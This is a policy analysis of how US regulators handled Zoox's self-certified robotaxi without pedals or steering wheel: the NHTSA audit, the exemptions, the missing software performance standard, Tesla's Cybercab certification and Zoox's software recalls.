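# Lessons from Zoox for governing autonomous AI systems

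## Zoox's self-certification and the regulator's answer

Zoox is a robotaxi company in Foster City, California, founded in 2014 and owned by Amazon. Its vehicle is a small electric carriage for city trips that can travel in either direction and has no steering wheel or pedals. Passengers summon it with an app, get in through sliding doors and sit facing each other. An automated driving system, made up of hardware and software, does all the driving in place of a person, and remote staff are available for unusual situations.

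In mid-2022 Zoox declared that this vehicle met every US safety standard that applied to it. Many of those standards assume a human driver, and the federal regulator questioned the declaration within weeks, starting a dispute that lasted three years. The dispute is relevant to autonomous AI more widely because a company had deployed an autonomous system in public under rules that assumed a human operator, and because much of the paperwork is now available to read.

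### How the US regulates vehicles

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, writes the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS, or the federal safety standards). These more than 60 standards set minimum requirements for brakes, lights, glass, crash protection and much else. A maker generally may not sell a new vehicle, or put one on the road, unless the vehicle complies with all applicable standards, as NHTSA restated in the Federal Register's *Zoox-Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption From Various Requirements* (2026). A maker whose design cannot comply can ask NHTSA for a temporary exemption, which comes with conditions.

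Under self-certification, the maker declares that a new vehicle complies and fixes a label to it saying so. No official inspects the model before it goes on sale, the maker submits no test reports, and NHTSA issues no approval. In a December 2020 notice of interpretation that later mattered a great deal to Zoox, NHTSA (2020) explained that the law gives the maker two separate duties. The vehicle must actually comply, and the maker must use "reasonable care" in certifying it, which means that it may not issue a certificate it has reason to know is false or misleading. A careful maker whose car breaks a standard may escape civil penalties, but it must still carry out a recall. In a recall, the maker formally reports that the product breaks a standard or has a safety defect, and must remedy it.

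NHTSA checks compliance after makers have certified their vehicles. It buys new vehicles and pays independent laboratories to run the official tests on them. If a vehicle fails, NHTSA treats the failure as evidence of noncompliance unless the maker can rebut it, and most makers then agree to a recall without contesting it.

In the European Union, by contrast, *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018) requires type approval before a new vehicle can be put on the market. The manufacturer provides about a dozen pre-production cars, and if they meet the requirements, a national authority issues a certificate that authorises sale, according to *New EU type-approval rules for safer and cleaner cars*, a question-and-answer sheet on the system. Authorities also spot-check at least one car already on the market for every 40,000 new registrations.

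The federal government is responsible for vehicle safety, and the states for licensing and registration, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Issues in Autonomous Vehicle Deployment* (2017). A robotaxi company therefore needs both a vehicle that is lawful under federal rules and a state's permission to run it without a driver. California requires autonomous vehicles to comply with the federal standards, but a federal exemption does not replace the state's permits. When NHTSA let Zoox charge fares in July 2026, the company still needed permits from two California agencies before it could do so there (Quartz, 2026).

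### From the label to the exemption

Zoox certified its vehicle on June 30, 2022, and announced the certification in July. It had told NHTSA that spring that it planned to certify the vehicle, and had invited agency staff to Foster City to see it. Ten weeks after the certification, NHTSA issued its *Special Order Directed to Zoox, Inc*, which demanded sworn answers to 20 questions, with penalties of up to $24,423 a day for failing to respond.

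Several of NHTSA's questions concerned how the rules applied to such an unusual vehicle. Federal regulations define a driver as the occupant seated immediately behind the steering control system, and NHTSA asked whether the vehicle had one. It also asked which end was the front and whether the vehicle had windshield wipers. Zoox had said on Twitter that it did not share cars' problem with rain on the windshield because "Zoox isn't a car." In its sworn reply of November 7, however, the company told NHTSA that it had chosen to classify the vehicle as a passenger car.

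On February 11, 2023, Zoox's robotaxi carried passengers on a public road for the first time, as a shuttle for Zoox employees. California had given it a permit based on the self-certification, according to InsideEVs' *Feds Reviewing Self-Certified Zoox Robotaxi After Public Road Debut*. Three weeks later, NHTSA opened a formal audit of how Zoox had certified the vehicle. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2023), the one-page summary that opened the audit, covers a single vehicle. The agency wanted to know how far Zoox had relied on "unilaterally developed test procedures," or on its own decisions that certain standards did not apply to such an unusual design.

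In 2024, three NHTSA employees went to a Zoox facility in Las Vegas with calipers, a ruler, scales and masking tape. Their report, which the agency sent to Zoox in December 2024 but did not publish, listed "apparent noncompliances" with eight standards. The Washington Post obtained a copy through a records request to California officials. Its article, which ran in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Robotaxis without a brake pedal or mirrors?*, mentions missing brake pedals, rearview mirrors, wipers and defoggers, as well as windshields made of the wrong type of glass. The missing steering wheel was not a violation because NHTSA had amended the relevant standards in 2022.

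In June 2025, Zoox applied for a demonstration exemption, which lets a company run listed noncompliant vehicles in trials but not charge fares. In its *Request for Exemption under 49 U.S.C. § 30114* (2025), Zoox did not concede that its certification was wrong. It wrote that the certification was "made in good faith under a reasonable and logical reading" of the standards, and that it was applying "in order to resolve this matter."

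On August 4, 2025, NHTSA granted the exemption and closed the audit, which by then covered 64 vehicles. In its closing summary, *ODI Resume* (2025), the agency called Zoox "an outlier in the industry" for certifying its vehicles instead of seeking an exemption, and referred to "multiple apparent noncompliances." It required Zoox to remove or cover every statement that the vehicle complied with all the standards. The exemption did not cover some vehicles from 2023, which Zoox had already taken off public roads.

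NHTSA described the noncompliance only as "apparent" throughout. Zoox lost its certification label, but the agency closed the file without formally deciding whether the vehicle broke any standard or whether Zoox had used reasonable care.

### Zoox's argument

Zoox explained its position best in its reply to the Special Order (Zoox, 2022). It started from the statute, which defines a safety standard as a minimum standard for vehicle *performance*. On this view, NHTSA should specify how well a vehicle must stop or protect its occupants and leave the engineering to the manufacturer. It also means that when a standard seems to require a particular piece of equipment, the regulator should ask what safety purpose the equipment served and whether the new design serves it too.

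Zoox could point to earlier cases in which NHTSA had adapted its reading of old rules to new technology. In 1997 a company asked the agency about electronic key cards. The theft-protection standard had been written without such cards in mind, but the agency answered that "we must apply it as best we can to your system." In 1999 it considered a hybrid car whose engine stopped and restarted by itself. Read literally, the rules forbade the engine to start while the car was in gear. NHTSA decided that they only forbade the *driver* to start it in gear, and allowed the design while it prepared to update the text. The most useful case for Zoox came in 2016, when the agency read a phrase about the service brake being "depressed" to include a brake that the vehicle applies by itself.

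Zoox also relied on the December 2020 notice, which withdrew an earlier NHTSA position. In 2016, when Google asked about a car with no manual controls, NHTSA had said that a maker could not certify a vehicle on which the agency was unable to run its official tests. Under the 2020 notice, a maker acting in good faith and with reasonable care could certify such a vehicle, and could rely on simulation, engineering analysis or a modified test.

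Zoox said it had seldom needed the latitude. Of 27 standards, it assessed 20 by the published NHTSA procedures exactly as written and four with minor adjustments. For the other three, it devised its own way of applying the vehicle's controls and left the rest of the procedure unchanged. Zoox hired many of the same test houses that NHTSA uses. It also argued that its position was simpler than other companies' because it had only one model and one use to consider, and because it would own and run the whole fleet and so could fix any problem quickly.

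These figures are less reassuring than they look because they describe how Zoox tested its vehicle, and a car without a brake pedal can still pass every braking test. Most of the eight apparent noncompliances reported in the press concerned missing equipment.

### The brake pedal, read both ways

Standard No. 135 covers the brakes of light vehicles. Most of it is about performance, such as stopping distances, but one paragraph, S5.3.1, requires the service brakes to be activated by a foot control.

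The public copy of Zoox's reply omits most of its standard-by-standard answers, including its exact argument on S5.3.1, but its general method suggests how that argument would run. The provision is meant to ensure that whoever is driving can reliably apply the brakes. When Congress passed the vehicle safety law in 1966, the driver was a person who braked with a foot. In this vehicle, the automated driving system drives and directly controls the brakes, so the purpose is met. A pedal would add nothing and might do harm, because, as the law firm Crowell & Moring points out, a passenger could press it by accident or on purpose and interfere with the driving system.

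NHTSA's answer is based on a distinction between a test and a requirement, which the agency had drawn in the same 2020 notice that Zoox relied on. For example, the official test for the electronic stability control standard, No. 126, uses a machine that turns the steering wheel in a precise pattern, so nobody can run it on a car without a steering wheel. But the steering wheel is only a means of testing whether the car stays within certain limits of rotation and sideways movement, as the standard requires. A maker who can show in another way that its car stays within those limits may certify it.

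S5.3.1 is different because it requires the foot control itself. NHTSA used this paragraph as its example, writing that a manufacturer could not certify a vehicle without a brake pedal and would need an exemption until the agency changed the rule. The agency added that without S5.3.1, a car with no pedal could be certified, even though braking tests elsewhere in the standard involve pressing one.

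NHTSA has a much stronger case under the law as it stood in June 2022. Its notice was 18 months old by then and described Zoox's situation almost exactly. Zoox knew about the notice. The Special Order refers to a January 2021 public comment in which the company disagreed with the agency's position on the brake standard. The old letters help Zoox less than they first seem to. The 2016 letter dealt with who or what presses the brake, under a different standard, and did not remove an equipment requirement. In the 1997 and 1999 cases, NHTSA itself interpreted the rules flexibly after a company asked, whereas Zoox made its own flexible interpretation after the agency had said no.

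Zoox has the stronger engineering argument. In June 2026 NHTSA proposed to drop the requirement for hand- or foot-operated brakes in vehicles that no human will ever drive, while keeping the stopping-distance requirements. The announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs*, also lists wipers and rearview mirrors as things such vehicles do not need. This is close to what Zoox had been saying all along, but it does not make the 2022 certificate right. An agency does not need a rulemaking to remove a requirement that never existed, and the 2020 notice had said that a rulemaking would be necessary. Zoox later applied for a commercial exemption, which allows paid service with a capped number of vehicles. According to the Federal Register, the application explained how design features, including the missing pedal, prevented the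 company from certifying compliance with parts of the standards. An exemption applicant more or less has to say this, but it is very different from the June 2022 label, which certified compliance.

### Whose fault was it?

Some of the trouble came from the rules, which are ambiguous in places. One standard says that certain controls "must be located so they are operable by the driver." If a driver is by definition a person behind a steering control, the Zoox vehicle has no driver. It is defensible to read the rule as automatically satisfied, because there is no driver who could be unable to reach the controls, or as impossible to satisfy. NHTSA had also reversed itself between 2016 and 2020 on what a maker could certify, and in 2022 it removed the obstacle to omitting a steering wheel but left other requirements for human drivers in place. In its exemption request, Zoox argued that all this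 left room for doubt, and that NHTSA could have settled the matter with a new interpretation.

That defence works for only some standards. It fails for the pedal, for the reasons above, and is doubtful for the wipers, where the text reads "Each vehicle shall have a power-driven windshield wiping system." In its 2022 rule accommodating vehicles without steering wheels, NHTSA had warned that a vehicle driven only by software would probably still need other rule changes or an exemption.

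When the inspection report came out, Zoox said that its discussions with NHTSA were about mirrors, wipers, a defroster and a brake pedal, all equipment that makes sense only for human drivers. It did not mention the windshields, which passengers can hit whoever is driving. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, an advocacy group, called the glass "a big screwup" and wondered what else a crash test might turn up. If this was a plain mistake, it is the kind that a company certifying its own vehicle can miss and an outside check is meant to catch. NHTSA later included the glazing standard in the commercial exemption, as its *Notice of grant of application for temporary exemption* records, so it evidently did not think the glass disqualified the vehicle.

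Phil Koopman, an expert on autonomous vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, took a harsher view. He told the Post that Zoox's strategy was to "get on the road and ask forgiveness later," in the hope of growing faster than regulators could react. His criticism has some merit, since other companies had read the same rules and reached the opposite conclusion. General Motors applied for an exemption for its own purpose-built robotaxi, and Waymo, the industry leader, kept human controls in its cars because, its co-chief executive said, the law required them. But Zoox acted openly. It announced its intention, invited the regulator in, and built a vehicle that visibly had no pedals. The exemption it declined to seek was not an easy alternative either, since as of March 2025 NHTSA had never granted one to an autonomous passenger vehicle.

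On this evidence, Zoox was wrong to decide a question it had no authority to decide. Self-certification normally leaves the manufacturer to judge whether its car meets the standard, which is a question of fact. Zoox also used it to judge a question of law, whether parts of the standard applied to a car like this at all, and its conclusion contradicted the regulator's published answer.

NHTSA shares the blame. It questioned Zoox quickly, but its inspection report came about two and a half years after the certification. Some of the certificate was hard to check, particularly the standards for which Zoox had altered the tests, but the pedal, mirrors and wipers were not. The agency had written in 2020 that it could verify some kinds of compliance by looking, and it said that public material on the vehicle had made it suspicious before it sent the Special Order. Meanwhile the vehicles stayed on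 the road. By March 2025 Zoox had completed thousands of trips with employees and guests and was preparing a public service in Las Vegas. Nevada's regulators took no action on the inspection report, and California's said the federal review was still going on and referred questions to NHTSA and Zoox.

It is hard to say how much the delay reduced safety, and the effect may have been very small. Matthew Wansley, a law professor at Cardozo School of Law who works on autonomous vehicles, said that the findings did not necessarily mean the vehicle was unsafe, and that they did not cover how well its software handled traffic. But this also means that the regulator and the company spent three years arguing about pedals, wipers and mirrors rather than the software that drives the car.

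Self-certification can work, and the US has relied on it for ordinary cars for more than half a century. The official tests fit those cars, so a false certificate is easy to expose. NHTSA buys the car, a laboratory runs the test, and a maker that got it wrong faces the expense of a recall. Most of that process did not suit Zoox. The company does not sell its vehicles, so the agency could not buy one from a dealer, and for seven of the 27 standards the official test did not quite suit the vehicle. NHTSA had foreseen this problem in 2020, when it wrote that for such designs it might have to examine the maker's reasons for certifying the vehicle rather than test it. With Zoox, that meant a questionnaire, an audit and a visit to take measurements with a ruler, which came after the vehicle had been carrying passengers for about a year or more.

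## Exemptions from old rules or new rules for driving software

Once NHTSA had disputed its certification, Zoox needed the agency's permission to keep its vehicles on the road. NHTSA granted a demonstration exemption in August 2025, which let Zoox carry members of the public for free, and a commercial exemption in July 2026, which let it charge them. Both excuse the vehicle from equipment rules written for human drivers. No federal rule covers how well software drives, and most of the argument over the exemptions is about whether NHTSA should have written one before granting them.

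### The demonstration exemption

Section 30114(a) of the vehicle safety law lets NHTSA exempt noncompliant vehicles for seven purposes, including research, demonstrations, racing and display. Until April 2025, the agency offered these exemptions only to imported vehicles. It exempted more than 460 imported self-driving vehicles from 2016 through 2025, according to NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026). After NHTSA opened the program to American-built vehicles, it answered Zoox's request within two months. NHTSA handles these requests by corresponding with the applicant, without the public comment period that a commercial exemption requires.

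In its letter granting the request, NHTSA (2025) set 28 conditions. The listed vehicles could use only mapped roads with speed limits of up to 40 miles per hour in Foster City, 25 in San Francisco and 45 in Clark County, Nevada, which includes Las Vegas. Zoox could not keep fares or sell the vehicles. It could run no more than 50 at a time until it had reported on a full month of driving, supplied performance figures for August and met with NHTSA to discuss them. A trained remote assistant had to be on duty whenever the vehicles were running, ready to stop any of them. The vehicles could not drive in heavy rain, snow, fog or smoke, in winds above 25 miles per hour, or on flooded or icy roads.

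Zoox also needed permission to change how the vehicles operated, and had to allow NHTSA 45 days to reply. It could use newer software that kept at least the same level of function, though NHTSA did not specify who would judge that. The permission expired after a year, and the agency could modify, suspend or revoke it at its discretion.

No ordinary carmaker faces limits like these, but some of them depend on the software they are meant to restrain. A vehicle can obey a ban on driving in heavy smoke only if it recognizes heavy smoke. Carrier Management (2026) reported that Zoox recalled all 105 of its vehicles in July 2026 because they might fail to do so. Outsiders also can't check every limit, because the public copy of the letter blacks out one condition completely, along with the software version and the type of figures Zoox had to supply for August.

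### The commercial exemption

To charge passengers, Zoox needed an exemption under section 30113 of the law and Part 555 of NHTSA's regulations. A company can apply on four grounds: economic hardship, a new safety feature, a low-emission vehicle, or overall safety. NHTSA granted Zoox's application on overall safety. On this ground, the maker has to show that obeying the standard would prevent it from selling a vehicle as safe overall as one that complies. In practice, the maker admits that its vehicle breaks a rule and argues that it is no less safe overall. Extra protection in one area can count in the maker's favor, and NHTSA's *Interim Part 555 Guidance and Enhanced Application Instructions* calls for a description of any safety features that the standards do not require. NHTSA must also find that the exemption serves the public interest.

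The two-year grant that NHTSA (2026) published on July 31, 2026, covers parts of eight standards. NHTSA was already rewriting most of them for vehicles without manual controls, according to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*.

| Standard | Subject | Rewrite, as of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No. 103 | Windshield defrosting and defogging | Proposed in March 2026 |
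| No. 104 | Windshield wiping and washing | Proposed in March 2026 |
| No. 108 | Lamps and reflectors | Planned |
| No. 111 | Rear visibility | Planned |
| No. 135 | Brakes | Proposed in June 2026 |
| No. 201 | Protection of occupants who hit the interior | Planned |
| No. 205 | Glass | Not on NHTSA's list |
| No. 208 | Occupant crash protection | Planned |

Zoox may deploy up to 2,500 vehicles in each of the two years but may not sell any of them to the public. Commercial exemptions had previously covered only vehicles built after the grant, which would have excluded Zoox's existing 105 vehicles, so NHTSA changed that regulation when it granted the exemption.

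This was the first commercial exemption for a self-driving passenger vehicle without manual controls, according to *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation*, a summary by the law firm Baker Donelson. The nearest precedent is NHTSA's 2020 exemption for a delivery vehicle made by Nuro. That vehicle had no seats and a top speed of 25 miles per hour, so Nuro could argue that rules protecting occupants served no purpose in it. Zoox carries people at up to 75 miles per hour and had to show that they would be as safe as in a car that meets the rules.

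In the past, NHTSA seldom attached conditions to commercial exemptions, and those it did attach were fixed for the life of the vehicle. Zoox's exemption permanently requires the company to accept oversight, but NHTSA put the operating terms in a separate document called an Operational Authorization. As the technology matures, Zoox can request a new authorization that covers more places or capabilities, and NHTSA can tighten the terms if something goes wrong. The agency reasons that a driving system may start out slow and local and later become much more capable, so terms fixed at the start would soon be unsuitable.

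The first terms resemble those of the demonstration letter. Zoox must always have remote assistants available and must not drive in bad weather. It must also tell NHTSA about major software and hardware releases, publish maps of where its vehicles run, and keep its remote operators in the United States. If NHTSA identifies an imminent safety risk, it can order the whole fleet to stop.

The exemption may last longer than two years. If Zoox files a proper renewal application at least 60 days before the exemption expires, it continues until NHTSA decides on the application. The public has less say over growth than over the original grant. New Operational Authorizations will go into the public docket under the guidance, which contains no mention of a comment period for them. Anyone who objects can petition NHTSA to change or end the exemption.

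### The missing test

NHTSA compared Zoox's vehicle with one that meets every federal standard. Those standards assume a competent driver. The comparison therefore covers questions such as whether the vehicle stops in as short a distance as a car with a brake pedal, but not whether the software will brake when a child steps into the road.

NHTSA acknowledged in the grant that there are no performance requirements for a driving system that replaces a human driver. In the same passage, quoted in Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026), the agency added that it had "no authority to require a higher level of safety performance" when deciding on an exemption.

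This is a reasonable reading of the law. Waymo's cars have steering wheels and pedals, so they need no exemption, and no federal standard tests their software. Requiring Zoox to pass a federal driving test just because its vehicle has no pedal would be strange. But the federal standards did not need to cover driving because the states examined and licensed human drivers. When software replaces the driver, a test that does not cover driving leaves out what probably matters most to safety. States can still demand evidence before they issue permits, though NHTSA describes the result as a patchwork.

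NHTSA did address the software, through the conditions of its decision. Jonathan Morrison, NHTSA's administrator, told Reuters that the systems on the Zoox vehicle were better than a compliant vehicle's, but that the agency still wanted "to make sure that the automated driving system will operate appropriately." NHTSA's guidance suggests but does not require that applicants describe how they tested their software, what incidents it has had and their safety case for it. Applicants must show in detail that the vehicle is safe without the required equipment, but they can choose whether to explain how the software decides when to brake.

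### Whether to wait for better evidence

The best argument for NHTSA's approach is that nobody can write the missing standard without experience on real roads. By law, a federal safety standard must be practicable and objective, and a maker must be able to tell from the test whether its vehicle passes. Such a standard is easy enough to write for stopping distance, but much harder for a junction where a police officer is waving traffic through a red light, because the right response depends on the situation. According to Baker Donelson, NHTSA said it wanted Zoox's reports partly as data for a national standard. In the meantime, one company owns the whole fleet, and NHTSA can stop it from operating.

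The R Street Institute, a think tank that has long argued for more flexible transport rules, supported exemptions when NHTSA administers them properly. It also wanted standards based on performance rather than particular equipment. Zoox's exemption moves toward such standards for brakes and visibility, but there is still no performance standard for the driving.

Cathy Chase, president of Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, thinks NHTSA is moving too fast. She told Axios that there seemed to be "a finger on the scale" in favor of mass deployment, and that there was no evidence yet that automated vehicles were safe. Her claim about evidence is too broad for the whole industry. An Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study found that Waymo's driverless cars crash less than human drivers, according to a Carrier Management headline. But Waymo's record doesn't show that Zoox's software is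 safe, so the objection is stronger when applied to Zoox alone. If staged permission is meant for learning, the company and the agency have so far done most of that learning in private, because the demonstration letter required Zoox to send its monthly reports to NHTSA but not to publish them.

TTD, a federation of transport unions, asked NHTSA to deny the exemption and write a federal framework instead. It also asked for data on every significant departure from expected performance, including each time a remote human had to step in. The data request is more persuasive. With 105 vehicles on the road, a total ban until a standard exists would have sacrificed a lot of information to prevent a fairly small risk. But the exemption allows 5,000 vehicles over two years, almost 50 times as many, and the case for a cautious trial weakens as the fleet grows. NHTSA has already tied fleet size to results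 in its demonstration letter, which limited Zoox to 50 vehicles until the agency had seen a month of results. NHTSA could require similar results before each wider Operational Authorization, and publish them.

### Old rules out, new rules in

People who would rather rewrite the standards want to delete requirements that make no sense without a human driver and to add requirements for the driving itself.

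NHTSA's work to remove old requirements is well under way. Its June 2026 brake proposal would drop the pedal requirement for driverless vehicles and revise definitions, warning lights and test procedures. The proposal was still not final in September, when NHTSA said it had begun eight such rulemakings in the past year. Existing standards would stay in force until NHTSA finished, according to Xinhua's *U.S. regulator opens probe into Tesla Cybercab self-certification* (2026).

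NHTSA has barely begun work on new rules for driving software. In March 2026 it announced that it was starting on performance requirements for driving systems, and in July it announced a three-year, $5 million project with SAE Industry Technologies Consortia, an engineering standards group, to gather data for them. Morrison expects the first standards by the end of the Trump administration, in January 2029. The project would run until the middle of 2029, so NHTSA will have to write the standards before the project ends to meet that date.

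Other governments have faced the same problem. On June 24, 2026, the United States voted with China, Japan and European countries for a global regulation on automated driving under the United Nations. The draft that NHTSA had put out for comment required makers to submit a valid safety case, run a safety management system and monitor their vehicles after deployment. That approach may be hard to turn into a US standard, because a federal standard needs an objective test and a safety case is an argument that somebody has to judge.

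Congress could change the law, but Baker Donelson reported after the grant that efforts to do so appeared to have stalled. A House committee's draft bill, the BUILD 250 Act, would require a safety case showing that an automated vehicle is at least as safe as one with a human driver. The bill would add this requirement to the rules for commercial vehicles such as trucks, which a different agency enforces.

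A lot depends on whether NHTSA updates its old standards before it sets one for driving software. The agency has said that individual exemptions may no longer be necessary once it has updated the old standards. A company could then certify a vehicle with no pedals, mirrors or wipers, although Zoox would still have to fix its glass or keep an exemption for it. But the cap, the remote assistants and the fleet-wide stop order are all conditions of the exemption, and they would end with it. If NHTSA removes the pedal requirement before it sets a driving standard, it will lose its main means of supervising the software in advance and will have to rely on crash reports, investigations and recalls.

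### Zoox's safety case

Zoox published its own safety case in August 2026, shortly after the grant, drawing on 3 million miles of data. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It usually starts with a broad claim, such as that a vehicle poses no unreasonable risk in a certain city, splits it into narrower claims, such as that the vehicle can detect pedestrians or handle a brake failure, and attaches tests or road data to each. This lets outsiders see which evidence supports each claim and where the evidence is weak.

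Zoox deserves some credit for publishing a safety self-assessment that federal law did not require. But the company itself chose what to claim, what evidence to offer and what level of safety was enough. In its guidance, NHTSA invites applicants to include the results of outside assessments but doesn't require any.

The mileage is also too low to show how Zoox's death rate compares with that of human drivers. Americans drive roughly 80 million miles for each traffic death. If Zoox's vehicles had covered 3 million miles without killing anyone, a standard rule of thumb, which divides three by the number of miles, would put the company's death rate below one per million miles with 95% confidence. That limit is about 80 times the human rate. Zoox would need around 240 million miles without a death to show in this way that it was no worse than human drivers. Three million miles can reveal a good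 deal about minor collisions, which are far more common. Any argument about deaths has to rely on simulation, engineering analysis and inference from smaller incidents, and those are the parts that most need an independent check.

### Tesla goes without

Zoox is subject to all these conditions because it asked for an exemption. Tesla did not ask for one for its Cybercab, a two-seat robotaxi with no steering wheel or pedals, and at the end of July 2026 it had still not explained how it would get the car approved. On September 3, Tesla began commercial service in Austin, Texas, and told NHTSA that it had certified the cars as meeting all applicable standards. NHTSA opened an audit of an estimated 1,000 vehicles the same day (NHTSA, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026).

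Tesla maintains that the federal rules on manual controls do not apply to its car (DaSilva, 2026, *Tesla Officially Launches Cybercab And Is Immediately Hit With NHTSA Safety Probe*). Zoox took a very similar position in 2022, and NHTSA's answer on the brake pedal had been public since 2020.

Some observers thought Zoox's exemption would help Tesla anyway. Rob Grant, a former executive at several self-driving companies, told Axios that NHTSA had now put on record that driving performance is not central to meeting the standards. He is right, so doubts about Tesla's camera-only driving system are unlikely to block its certification. A bigger legal obstacle is that the brake standard still calls for a foot control, which the Cybercab doesn't have.

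On September 10, NHTSA sent Tesla 21 requests to answer under oath. *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the agency asked about the foot control, the mirrors and the turn signals, which are supposed to cancel when the steering wheel turns back. It also asked whether Tesla had used temporary controls to certify the car. Temporary controls might explain why NHTSA's summary describes the Cybercab as lacking "permanently attached" controls. If Tesla fitted a wheel and pedals for certification and then removed them, it could have broken a separate rule against disabling required safety equipment.

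Tesla asked for eight more weeks, and NHTSA gave it until October 30. Tesla has replied, but the public version contains only one sentence, in which Tesla declares the entire file confidential. Zoox's 2022 reply was heavily redacted but still gave its general reasoning, so the public now knows less about how Tesla certified its car than it knew about Zoox at the same stage. Tesla hopes to deliver Cybercabs to customers by the end of the year, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Safety Agency Sets Oct. 30 Deadline for Tesla Cybercab Answers* (2026).

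*Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating* (Stan, 2026) contrasts Zoox, which asked for permission and received it, with Tesla, which certified itself and was investigated. The comparison overstates the benefits of asking. Zoox also certified itself at first, and it waited four years for federal permission to charge a fare. Tesla was already in commercial service when its investigation began, with no federal cap on its fleet, no duty to publish maps and no Operational Authorization.

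The ban on noncompliant vehicles applies to Tesla as much as to Zoox, and NHTSA has acted faster this time. It opened the Cybercab audit on the first day of service, but opened Zoox's eight months after the company certified its vehicle. The Zoox audit lasted more than two years and ended with an exemption rather than a penalty. If the Tesla audit ends in a recall, other companies will have a good reason to apply for an exemption before they launch. If it lasts as long as Zoox's did, NHTSA may issue the new brake rule before the audit ends. Cars built before the rule would still be noncompliant, but NHTSA would be pursuing Tesla for omitting a brake pedal it no longer considers necessary in driverless cars.

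## Recalls and incident reports after deployment

NHTSA learns about software faults in deployed robotaxis mainly through the recalls and incident reports their operators file. Zoox has filed five recalls since March 2025. Waymo, which runs a much larger fleet, filed several in 2026, and its record is a good test of whether a recall fixes the fault.

### What a recall is when one company owns the fleet

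US law treats an automated driving system as motor vehicle equipment, so a safety defect in its software requires a recall. The maker's report to NHTSA describes the fault, the vehicles affected, how the maker learned of it and what it will do. The filing deadline runs from when the maker decides that a defect exists, not from the first incident. The maker of an ordinary car must then write to the owners and offer a free repair, but some owners never bring the car in.

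Zoox explained in its recall filing, published as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025), that it has no owners or dealers to notify because it owns and runs its whole fleet and has never sold its driving system. It installs new software on every vehicle itself, so the recall adds only a public admission that the old software had a defect and a legal duty to remedy it. NHTSA follows up on the remedy. When Waymo filed a recall in 2026 with only temporary weather restrictions and new maps, NHTSA told it to amend the filing once it had a proper fix.

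| What prompted the recall | Vehicles | Last fix | Filing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard braking before two motorcycle crashes, April 2024 | 258 | November 7, 2024 | March 2025 |
| Crash with a car in Las Vegas, April 8, 2025 | 270 | By May 8, 2025 | By May 8, 2025 |
| Collision with an e-scooter in San Francisco | 270 | May 2025 | May 2025 |
| Lane crossings near intersections, from August 2025 | 332 | December 19, 2025 | December 22, 2025 |
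| Heavy smoke at a fire scene, June 20, 2026 | 105 | July 15, 2026 | July 16, 2026 |

News coverage through November 2026 shows no sixth recall. The larger totals include test cars with safety drivers as well as robotaxis.

Zoox also moved quickly after the Las Vegas crash. A car approached the robotaxi's lane at speed, and the software expected it to keep going, so the robotaxi slowed and steered right. The car stopped instead, and the robotaxi braked too late to avoid it. The robotaxi was empty, and the crash caused only minor damage. Over the next month, Zoox paused all driverless operations, found the cause and updated every vehicle, according to the company's statement in James (2025), *Zoox issues software recall following Las Vegas incident*.

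### The hard-braking and lane-crossing recalls

The hard-braking recall took much longer. It began with two crashes in four days in April 2024, both involving test vehicles with safety drivers. In Las Vegas, the software braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist riding alongside, and a motorcycle accelerating to overtake hit the vehicle from behind. In San Francisco, the software wrongly predicted a collision and braked hard in front of a motorcycle riding between lanes.

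According to the chronology Zoox gave NHTSA, the company took temporary containment measures the day after each crash and reported both crashes to the agency. NHTSA opened an investigation on May 10. Zoox released new software to its test vehicles on July 30 and to its driverless robotaxis on November 7. It kept meeting with NHTSA through the winter and maintained that neither problem was a defect. It argued that both were unlikely and of low severity, that neither had recurred since April, and that neither had ever occurred on a driverless robotaxi. On March 6, 2025, its safety committee decided to file a recall anyway, "in light of NHTSA's position" and to promote transparency.

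The last fix was already four months old when Zoox filed the recall, so the recall itself repaired nothing. Zoox's argument has some merit, because if every improvement to driving software counted as a recall, the word would soon mean very little. But a clean record after the fix doesn't show whether the old software was defective, and the old software had contributed to two crashes in a week. Zoox called the recall voluntary, but it filed ten months into a federal investigation.

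In the lane-crossing case, Zoox found the fault before it caused a crash. On August 26, 2025, a robotaxi made a wide right turn, crossed partly into the opposing lane and stopped in front of oncoming traffic. Zoox then searched its data for similar events and by December 5 had found 62 cases in which a vehicle crossed a lane line unnecessarily. It traced these to software that mislabeled double-parked vehicles, reacted badly to sudden route changes, and made clumsy attempts to avoid blocking intersections.

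Zoox released a partial fix on November 7 and kept looking for other causes. The safety committee decided on a recall on December 16, the final update went out on December 19, and Zoox filed the recall three days later. Nobody had collided with any of the vehicles. But the affected software had been on public roads since March, and Zoox opened its free service to the public that year. Its chronology includes no pause in driving, although it had paused the driverless fleet after the Las Vegas crash. The difference is hard to justify on safety grounds alone, because a vehicle stopped in an oncoming lane could cause a far worse crash than the one in Las Vegas.

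### What a recall adds

These cases support part of the argument for recalls. Zoox could update every vehicle it had on public roads within days of finishing new software, which no maker of privately owned cars can count on. The filings are public, and almost everything known about the 62 lane crossings comes from one of them. The hard-braking case shows that NHTSA can get a company to acknowledge a defect it has spent months denying.

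Morrison, NHTSA's administrator, defended the agency's record by saying that when it sees unsafe behavior, "we jump on that really quickly," according to Associated Press' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026). NHTSA did open the hard-braking investigation quickly, 12 days after the second crash, but the recall was slower.

Critics mainly object that a recall comes after other road users have borne the risk. This is partly unavoidable, since a company can't recall software for a fault nobody has found. But the delay matters more when a company keeps its vehicles on the road while it looks for the cause, as Zoox apparently did for more than three months in 2025. Filing earlier might not have produced a fix sooner, but the public would have learned about the fault while they were still exposed to it.

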